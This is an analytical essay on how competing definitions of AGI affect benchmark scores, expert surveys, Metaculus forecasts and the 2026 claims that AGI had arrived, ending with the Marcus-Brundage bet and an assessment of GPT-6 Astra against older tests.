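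Small disagreements can also change the score by a whole point or more. For each version of the pattern puzzles, a system gets nothing below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that. If one grader put a model at the 88th percentile and another put it at the 91st, one would give it 1 point and the other 2. For understanding images and video, a system earns 2 points if it is proficient at one of five tasks and 4 if it is proficient at all five, so a disagreement about only the fifth task would change the total by 2 points.

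Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. This is fair for an unusual case but less satisfactory for the published totals, because the paper does not report how often two graders agreed. Agreement is not hard to measure. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the paper, also led the study of freelance projects in which evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. If the definition were 100 one-point decisions and two graders agreed on 94 of them, their totals could differ by up to 6 points. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two similar models, but it would not cast doubt on GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4.

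Outsiders cannot exactly repeat the part of the grading that uses two sets of pattern puzzles, because Hendrycks and colleagues keep the puzzles private. This secrecy also prevents companies from training models on the answers. Fourati did not grade the models again, so any errors in the published scores carry over into the coherence score.

### The 33 authors

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, helped write the definition. So did the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. Agreement on one description of AGI among people with such different backgrounds and opinions is useful because they can now argue about a model's memory or reasoning without first arguing about the term.

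The 33 authors' agreement is not evidence that GPT-5 deserved 57%. Two people grading the model independently would provide better evidence than 33 endorsing one set of scores. The agreement also doesn't show that ten equally weighted abilities are the right choice, since "A Definition of AGI" says that other weights could be reasonable. An author could sign without believing that the definition covered everything AGI should be able to do. Marcus's own list of five tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the 2025 definition leaves out along with other physical work.

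The 33 authors were not a representative sample of experts. Six gave the Center for AI Safety, the organization Hendrycks directs, as an affiliation. McGrew provided expertise in CHC theory, but the researchers who wrote the two 2019 articles on its limitations were not among the 33. Nor were Chollet, Legg and Morris, who had each published a rival account of general intelligence.

Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties and the 2025 definition both include memory, reasoning and perception, but DeepMind lists learning, attention and social cognition separately, while the 2025 definition does so for mathematics, general knowledge and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they test social skills under other headings. For example, they count understanding what other people believe as reasoning, and recognizing facial expressions as vision. A model with very poor social skills would therefore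 lose only a few points on their definition but would have an obvious gap in DeepMind's profile.

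## How the definition changes the forecast date

Two people may give different dates for AGI because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they are forecasting different events. When one person forecasts two events, the beliefs about the technology are the same, so the effect of the event is easier to see. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates how much longer it will take until AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs, since companies have to adopt it and regulators have to let them. He thinks there is a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of 2044 for the second event.

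His uncertainty about progress is larger than that decade. For the 90% definition alone, he gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. A ten-year difference between two published dates could therefore come from the definitions or from uncertainty about progress. The best way to isolate the effect of the definition is to ask random samples of the same group different questions.

### Every task or every occupation

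AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour, which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore the advantages of simply being human, as in jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents were assigned a question at random, so differences in opinion between the two groups are unlikely to explain a large gap between their forecasts.

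The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. This gap is odd because jobs are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job too, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or very soon after. The gap has appeared in every edition of the survey, starting in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of that year's 352 respondents.

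| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the response rate was 10%, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also already 21 months old when they appeared.

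Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about automating midwifery will probably give a later date than someone who read "every task" and thought of translation.

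If this explanation is right, the 69-year gap comes from the thoughts that each wording brings to mind, since the two definitions describe nearly the same event. The format of the question had a similar effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance of it arriving by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the same definition, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second.

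The published years also depend on how AI Impacts analyses the answers. Each person gives only three points, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's points and averages the curves. The year 2047 is where the average curve crosses 50%, not the date that a typical researcher wrote down. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement calls. These probably matter most for full automation. The 2023 forecast for it, 2116, was 93 years away, well beyond the 50 years at which the fixed-date format usually stopped, so it partly depends on the shape of curve the analysts chose.

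The choice of definition affects early dates less. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the dates for a 50% chance. A government planning for an early arrival would reach fairly similar conclusions from either forecast.

A looser definition doesn't always produce an earlier forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a different survey, set a lower bar in 2019 by defining human-level machine intelligence as the ability to accomplish "every or almost every task" that people can currently do. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2060, almost exactly what AI Impacts found for "every task" in 2016 and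 2022. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it suggests that many researchers were forecasting their own idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the word "almost".

Forecasts of specific tasks have been much steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48. This is partly because a task expected in eight years can't move 13 years earlier. It is also easier to predict when a robot will fold a shirt than when machines will be able to do everything.

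The news site Cybernews used a definition that machines could meet much more easily when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, these groups made up two-thirds of respondents. The definition doesn't require a system to do every task or to cost less than human labour, and it doesn't count physical work. These differences probably explain part of why the forecasts are earlier than 2042, but the poll was small, and its respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress than the researchers who answered in December 2024.

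### Metaculus and its checklists

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, avoids vague wording by listing tests that a system must pass. In July 2026 copies of its two well-known AGI questions, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the "first general" system.

| Requirement | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner contest's silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
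| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS with a single answer to each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
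| Unity | One system, able to explain its answers and report its progress in the game | One system, able to explain its answers and report its progress on the model |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", which most readers resolve without noticing. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The unity requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of narrow programs, which could pass Nilsson's employment test.

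Since a system has to meet every requirement, the date of arrival is the date of the slowest one:

date = latest of (conversation, knowledge, programming, assembly, unity)

If AI passed every other test in 2026 but no robot could assemble the Ferrari until 2032, the answer would be 2032. The October 2032 date may therefore be mostly a forecast about robotics. It has little bearing on when AI will meet the 2025 definition, which leaves out physical work. A forecast for that definition depends on expected progress in AI memory instead.

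The median forecast for the weak question was still two years away, even though its creators chose tasks that a typical university-educated person could easily complete, and the leading models of 2026 can do much harder mathematics than the SAT contains. The conditions attached to the tests probably explain this. Companies train language models on a large part of the internet, which contains many more than ten SAT exams, and an outsider can't easily check what a company removed. Somebody also has to run all the tests on one system. A machine with every ability on the list could exist for some time before anyone met these conditions, so the forecast is partly a prediction of what testers will do.

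### 2050 and mid-2028

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In June 2026 it published their median dates for AGI, which were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published an update in which its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, so comparing their dates doesn't show who is right.

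The Institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. These occupations include programmers, accountants, diplomats, novelists and family therapists, and AGI would be delayed if machines were only average in even one of them.

The date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives an approximate chance of AGI by 2050:

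0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The calculation is approximate, because the experts' separate medians may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's estimates would be. Still, the unconditional 50% point would be some years after 2050, so reading 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not overstates their confidence.

An automated coder is a much narrower target. AI Futures considers it reached when a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The system would correspond to one occupation on the Institute's long list, in one kind of company, and wouldn't need to be good at diplomacy.

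The amount of code that AI writes is another separate measure. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code it merged, and AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 5.7 days' work for each day that a person worked. Neither figure shows that the companies could do without their engineers. Even if AI writes all the code, a company still needs its engineers if they also decide what a program should do and find out why it doesn't do it.

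*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research and development projects by mid-2028. Kokotajlo expects the automated coder at about the same time, but automating research projects is a broader target because it also includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The paper adds that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

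One person could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI, by the Institute's definition, in 2050, but would have to explain why the remaining work would take 22 years once AI companies had practically unlimited programmers. A shortage of computing power could explain the gap, as could a few occupations that resist automation for decades. But Kokotajlo expects automated coding to speed up AI research considerably, so he would reject a gap that long. The two forecasts therefore probably rest on conflicting beliefs, even though their dates are compatible. AI Futures also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a fairer comparison with the Institute's 2050 date.

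### Khoja's forecast for the 2025 definition

Shortly after the 2025 definition appeared, Adam Khoja, one of its 33 authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott used it to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They ask how large an advance is needed in each of the seven abilities where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

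Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix models' weaknesses in vision, though the evidence is mixed. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. But even the best models barely beat chance at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think this may need more fundamental advances. They reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That has been true for much of the past decade, but it is weak evidence about this particular ability.

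Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of the marks that models lose on reasoning to poor vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the puzzle instead of seeing the picture, and with the description they did better than most people. An engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles that had been enlarged without changing their logic, a change people would hardly notice. ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen, which supports Khoja and Hiscott's optimism about puzzles of this kind.

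Khoja and Hiscott think hearing will be easy to improve because companies have given it little attention. A start-up called Sesame AI had already built voice models that outperformed those of the largest companies, and they think better-labelled recordings and shorter delays would close much of the gap. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates faster than people but is slower at some tasks that involve sound, pictures or using a computer, partly because it reasons at length about simple things. Khoja and Hiscott expect cost and speed to keep improving steadily.

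Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, was already at or above human level for text. The missing points were for sound and pictures. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space it has seen from several angles, the score rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5, still below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott argue that what worked for text will probably work for sound and pictures too.

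The problem with retrieving stored knowledge is that models make up answers. GPT-5 did so on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often, approaching the human rate. This is one of the better arguments in the article, because it shows that a competitor had already solved most of the problem with known methods.

Khoja and Hiscott think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. A model's weights are fixed after training, so the model starts each session without anything it learned in the last one. They consider this the most uncertain obstacle, but think a standard breakthrough will probably be enough. As evidence that the problem is getting attention, they quote Sam Altman on users' demand for memory and Dario Amodei on possibly updating a model's weights while it works, and mention that Demis Hassabis had called memory a key missing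 capability.

Attention from three chief executives is weak evidence about timing. Companies have focused closely on hallucinations for years without eliminating them. Khoja and Hiscott also don't estimate how often standard breakthroughs happen, and this rate affects the date more than anything they say about hearing or speed.

Only Khoja puts numbers on the result, giving a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The 2025 definition, which he helped write, requires 100%, so his target is slightly easier to reach. A model with full marks in nine abilities and 6 points out of 10 for memory storage would score 96% and satisfy the forecast, even though it might forget much of what a user told it a week earlier.

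His forecast also depends on several problems being solved by the same date. If each of the seven abilities had a 90% chance of reaching the required level by the end of 2028, and progress on one had nothing to do with progress on another, the chance for all seven would be:

0.9⁷ = 48%

Khoja doesn't need to be quite this confident about each ability, because models usually improve at several together and a 95% threshold leaves room for small failures. But anyone who gives memory only an even chance by 2028 would have to be certain of all the others to agree with him.

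### Drawing a line through 27% and 57%

A simpler method is to extend the trend in the total. OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 27%, in March 2023, and GPT-5, which scored 57%, 29 months later in August 2025. A straight line through the two gives:

gain per month = (57 − 27) / 29 = 1.03 points

months from 57% to 100% = (100 − 57) / 1.03 = 42

Forty-two months after August 2025 is February 2029. The same line passes 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's median. The match may make his forecast look better supported than it is, because the line doesn't account for the obstacles he was writing about.

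Both models scored zero for memory storage. Extending a straight line through those scores gives zero at every later date, and without that ability's 10 points the total can't exceed 90%, even if the other nine abilities reach full marks. The line for the total doesn't show this limit because it doesn't take into account which abilities the points come from. Some of the abilities that contributed to the earlier rise, such as mathematics, already had full marks by August 2025 and can't add any more points.

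The effect is large when each ability gets its own line. Besides storage, two others, speed and the retrieval of stored knowledge, had the same marks in both models. Working memory gained only 2 points in 29 months. Suppose that every ability continues at its own rate and stops at 10. In February 2029, five of them have full marks, vision has 9.7 and working memory has 6.9, while retrieval, speed and storage are still at 4, 3 and 0:

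50 + 9.7 + 6.9 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 73.6%

Extending the same two sets of scores in a straight line to the same month gives a total of 100% if one adds the scores before extending the line, and 74% if one adds them afterwards.

The lower figure isn't a good forecast either. GPT-4 scored zero for both reasoning and hearing, while GPT-5 scored 7 points for reasoning and 6 for hearing. A forecast that extended the earlier zeros would have missed both gains. An ability can stay at zero for years and then rise quickly once someone finds a method that works. Past scores for memory storage are therefore almost no help in predicting the date, and a forecaster has to rely on arguments about how difficult the problem is.

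### Disagreement about the same target

People still disagree when they forecast the same thing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answer identically worded questions. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a better definition wouldn't remove either.

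Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, made one of the better sceptical cases in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott wrote their article partly in response. Their forecast differs from his partly because Karpathy defined AGI as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and they don't claim that their definition matches his. But he also forecast something closer to their target, an AI agent that could work like an employee or an intern. He thought such an agent would need to learn continually, handle more than text and use a computer reliably. Khoja and Hiscott list similar requirements but disagree with him about how long it will take to meet them.

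Karpathy bases his main argument on his experience with self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first "nine", and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first. He said his team got through two or three nines in roughly five years there. At a rate of one every two years, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its assignments today would need six years to reach 99.99%. He also pointed out that driverless taxis still depend on people in remote centres who help when a car gets stuck, so the companies have moved some of the driver's work out of passengers' sight.

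The comparison with self-driving cars has limits, because a car has to get it right the first time, whereas a colleague or another program can check a spreadsheet before anyone relies on it. Many employers would use an assistant that was right 99% of the time. The 2025 definition is even more lenient, because most of its tests have a pass mark and don't require near-perfect reliability over months of work. Even if Karpathy is right about the nines, a model could score 95% well before it became a dependable employee.

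Events since his forecast have mostly favoured the faster view. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Someone who still expects AGI to take until 2035 has to explain why this progress would slow down.

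Alexander lists some possible reasons. The world could run short of computing power in about 2028, and better methods may depend on computing power more than researchers think. Improvement could become harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. Notes and other makeshift forms of memory might also fail to replace real learning on the job. However, AI that does AI research could speed up progress. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his forecast, because nobody knows how much faster research goes when there is far more talent than computing power to run experiments.

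Karpathy's argument about memory has been the hardest part of his case to refute. An agent can finish a two-day research task in one long session with good notes, but that doesn't show it would be better at the job after a month. Khoja expects one breakthrough to supply that ability, which engineers would then improve as they have improved models' other abilities. Karpathy expected a much longer series of repairs. If a model spent several months in an unfamiliar job and kept getting better without its makers retraining it, a forecast of a decade would look far too long.

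## The arrival claims of 2026 and the case for dropping the term

Some people make no forecast for AGI because they think it already exists. The first prominent claims date from 2023. That March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long account of their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. As their standard, they used a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI, lacking long-term memory and continual learning, among other things. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

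Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dropped the word "incomplete" and argued that language models were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas defended the claim, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and its users can then ask it almost anything. He doesn't think people work this way, since someone who can no longer speak after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. The argument explains well why language models are broad, but it doesn't supply the standard of performance that Morris and colleagues call for.

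### A company that lasts a few months

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a system would be AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Geo News, 2026). His example was an agent that could, in theory, create a viral web series or a popular app. According to the trade magazine R&D World, the business in this example was worth a billion dollars only briefly before it "kind of dies away". Huang put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero.

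Huang's answer is much weaker than Fridman's question. Running a company means hiring people, dealing with lawsuits and surviving a bad year, while an app can become popular through luck. Suppose an app has one chance in a million of going viral, and people set a million agents to make one each. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = 63%

The successful agent would be no more capable than the 999,999 others. A better test would require the same agent to succeed repeatedly, or to keep one business going for several years.

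One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more modest test from late 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, and estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor service, so the trial tested only the planning of a business.

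In the One Useful Thing post, Mollick defined AGI as an AI that can match the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on a computer, which he admits excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. His verdict on the model was "almost", or "Jagged AGI". Its remaining weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgment. It wrote a research paper on company registration fees that was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis without cutting anything. When it built a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results alone, so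 this is one expert user's opinion, though he did state his definition before giving the verdict.

### The comment in *Nature*

The most carefully argued arrival claim of 2026 appeared in *Nature* in February, in a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes the comment and prints replies from readers, several of them philosophers.

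The four defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary but that some cases are clear, since people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The four argued that if we judge machines the same way, current language models qualify, on better evidence than we usually require for a person.

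They also answered several objections. They argued that a system does not need a body to be intelligent, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. It does not need goals of its own either, they said, since people would call an oracle intelligent even if it gave accurate answers only when asked. They also argued that learning from far more data than children do does not make models less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a single year.

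The chess example works only if intelligence is the skill a system ends up with. Chollet would consider the player who needed one year more intelligent. The example also understates how much more training models need than people. One player took ten times as long as the other, but leading models train on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from tens of millions. Elisa Freschi, one of the readers, takes a gap of this size as a sign that babies recognize patterns in a way that models do not.

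Daniel Story, another reader, found an inconsistency. The four define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some human cognitive tasks involve moving about, the four say that requiring an AI to do them is biased in favour of humans. They could answer that controlling one's body isn't a cognitive task. That would save the argument, but their conclusion would then depend on which tasks they count as cognitive.

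The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the strongest objection. He started from Block's point that a giant list of stored replies could produce the right behaviour, and argued that anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour should use all the evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. We know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so it isn't prejudice to ask for more evidence of intelligence from a model than from a stranger.

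This is a good reason to demand harder tests, but it doesn't show that a model would fail them. It also matters less to people who define AGI by performance, as Morris and colleagues do, because by that definition an imitation that performs as well as the real thing is good enough.

Another criticism, made in *Turing cycles* (2026), is that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two meant the same. A ten-year-old has general intelligence, but nobody would expect a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities to do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI. A reader could therefore accept all the comment's claims about general intelligence and still deny that AGI, as the Charter defines it, has arrived.

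### Brockman and Huang on Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring of 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman now personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to that model. A few days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

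AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman's description from the spring comes closest, and OpenAI's own results for Astra fall some way short of it. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A model that can do "almost any" task should score higher. However, many people might also fail these tasks, so a fair comparison would need human scores on them.

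The consultancy Forrester did state a definition, which it published 13 months before applying it to Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first of four stages. The model "just barely" crosses the threshold for learning by itself. For collaboration, the first stage requires only that a system ask questions to clarify a user's goals, and Astra does this unreliably. It does not adapt to someone's preferences over months, as a colleague would. Because Forrester fixed its definition in advance, nobody can accuse it of choosing one to suit Astra. But the first stage is a low standard, and many people who read "AGI is here" will imagine something nearer the fourth.

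| When | Who | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues | The psychologists' statement of 1994 | Early, incomplete AGI |
| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Generality, with no level of performance | AGI |
| February 2026 | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by behaviour | General intelligence |
| March 2026 | Huang | A billion-dollar company, however short-lived | AGI |
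| September 2026 | Brockman, Huang | None stated | AGI |
| After Astra's release | Forrester | The first of its own four stages | AGI, "barely competent" |
| Late 2026 | Mollick | Most experts, at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost |

### What the sceptics asked for

The sceptics applied different standards too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if researchers failed to find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh and Brockman could both be right about Astra, because one such failure would refute a claim about "all" capabilities but not Brockman's claim about "almost any", which allowed for exceptions.

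Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he could but did nothing for him that he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd objection to calling Astra AGI, because most definitions require a machine to match people, not surpass them. Goertzel is a mathematician with decades of experience in AI, so a machine that could do everything he can would easily pass. The missing creative spark is a more serious objection, but only under a definition that includes creativity, such as Demis Hassabis's.

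Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the way models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. It should be more compact than a person and have read much less, yet learn and reason much better. Like Chollet, Bach emphasizes efficiency, but his standard is stricter, since no human would meet it either.

Gary Marcus made his case in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, before Astra existed. He called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said that users fall for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in any program that talks. He argued that models fail when a problem differs enough from their training data, a criticism he had made of neural networks since 1998. He also questioned the goal of general intelligence, and his favourite example of AI is AlphaFold 3, a narrow system. When Huang declared in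 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with a list of ten tasks.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed on the list in December 2024 as the basis for a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they wrote that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They expected ordinary adults to manage the first four, experts the next two, and only the most able people the last four.

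1. Watch a new film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
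6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays that deserve an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 must involve little or no human help. Ten completely separate programs would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at a reasonable cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Judges whom both men accept will decide what was feasible by the end of 2027, so a system doesn't fail a task merely because nobody bothered to try it. If the systems manage eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they don't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. As an ordinary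 wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was at least:

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%

A system that did the first six tasks would still need two of the last four. As one reader commented, very few people could do any of tasks 7 to 9, so this looks closer to superhuman ability than to AGI. The proof task is also stricter than it sounds. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge was set up, the two men suggested testing it on 20 papers from different fields, with success on all 20 required. A system that handled 97% of such papers would pass only about half the time:

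0.97²⁰ = 54%

Even so, Marcus and Brundage's list leaves out physical work, because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in robotics. It also doesn't test whether a system remembers what someone told it last week, so a program could do eight of the ten tasks and still score zero for long-term memory storage under the 2025 definition.

### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society published an assessment of Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. The clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. For Turing's imitation game, the Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable, since a newer model from the same company is unlikely to be worse at conversation, but it doesn't test Astra directly.

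The Society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. When Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed the test in 2001, programmers usually wrote the rules of a story-writing program by hand, so a story they could not explain would have been remarkable. The designers of a language model can rarely explain any particular sentence it writes, good or bad. Passing the test is therefore now better evidence of how little engineers understand their models than of how creative the models are.

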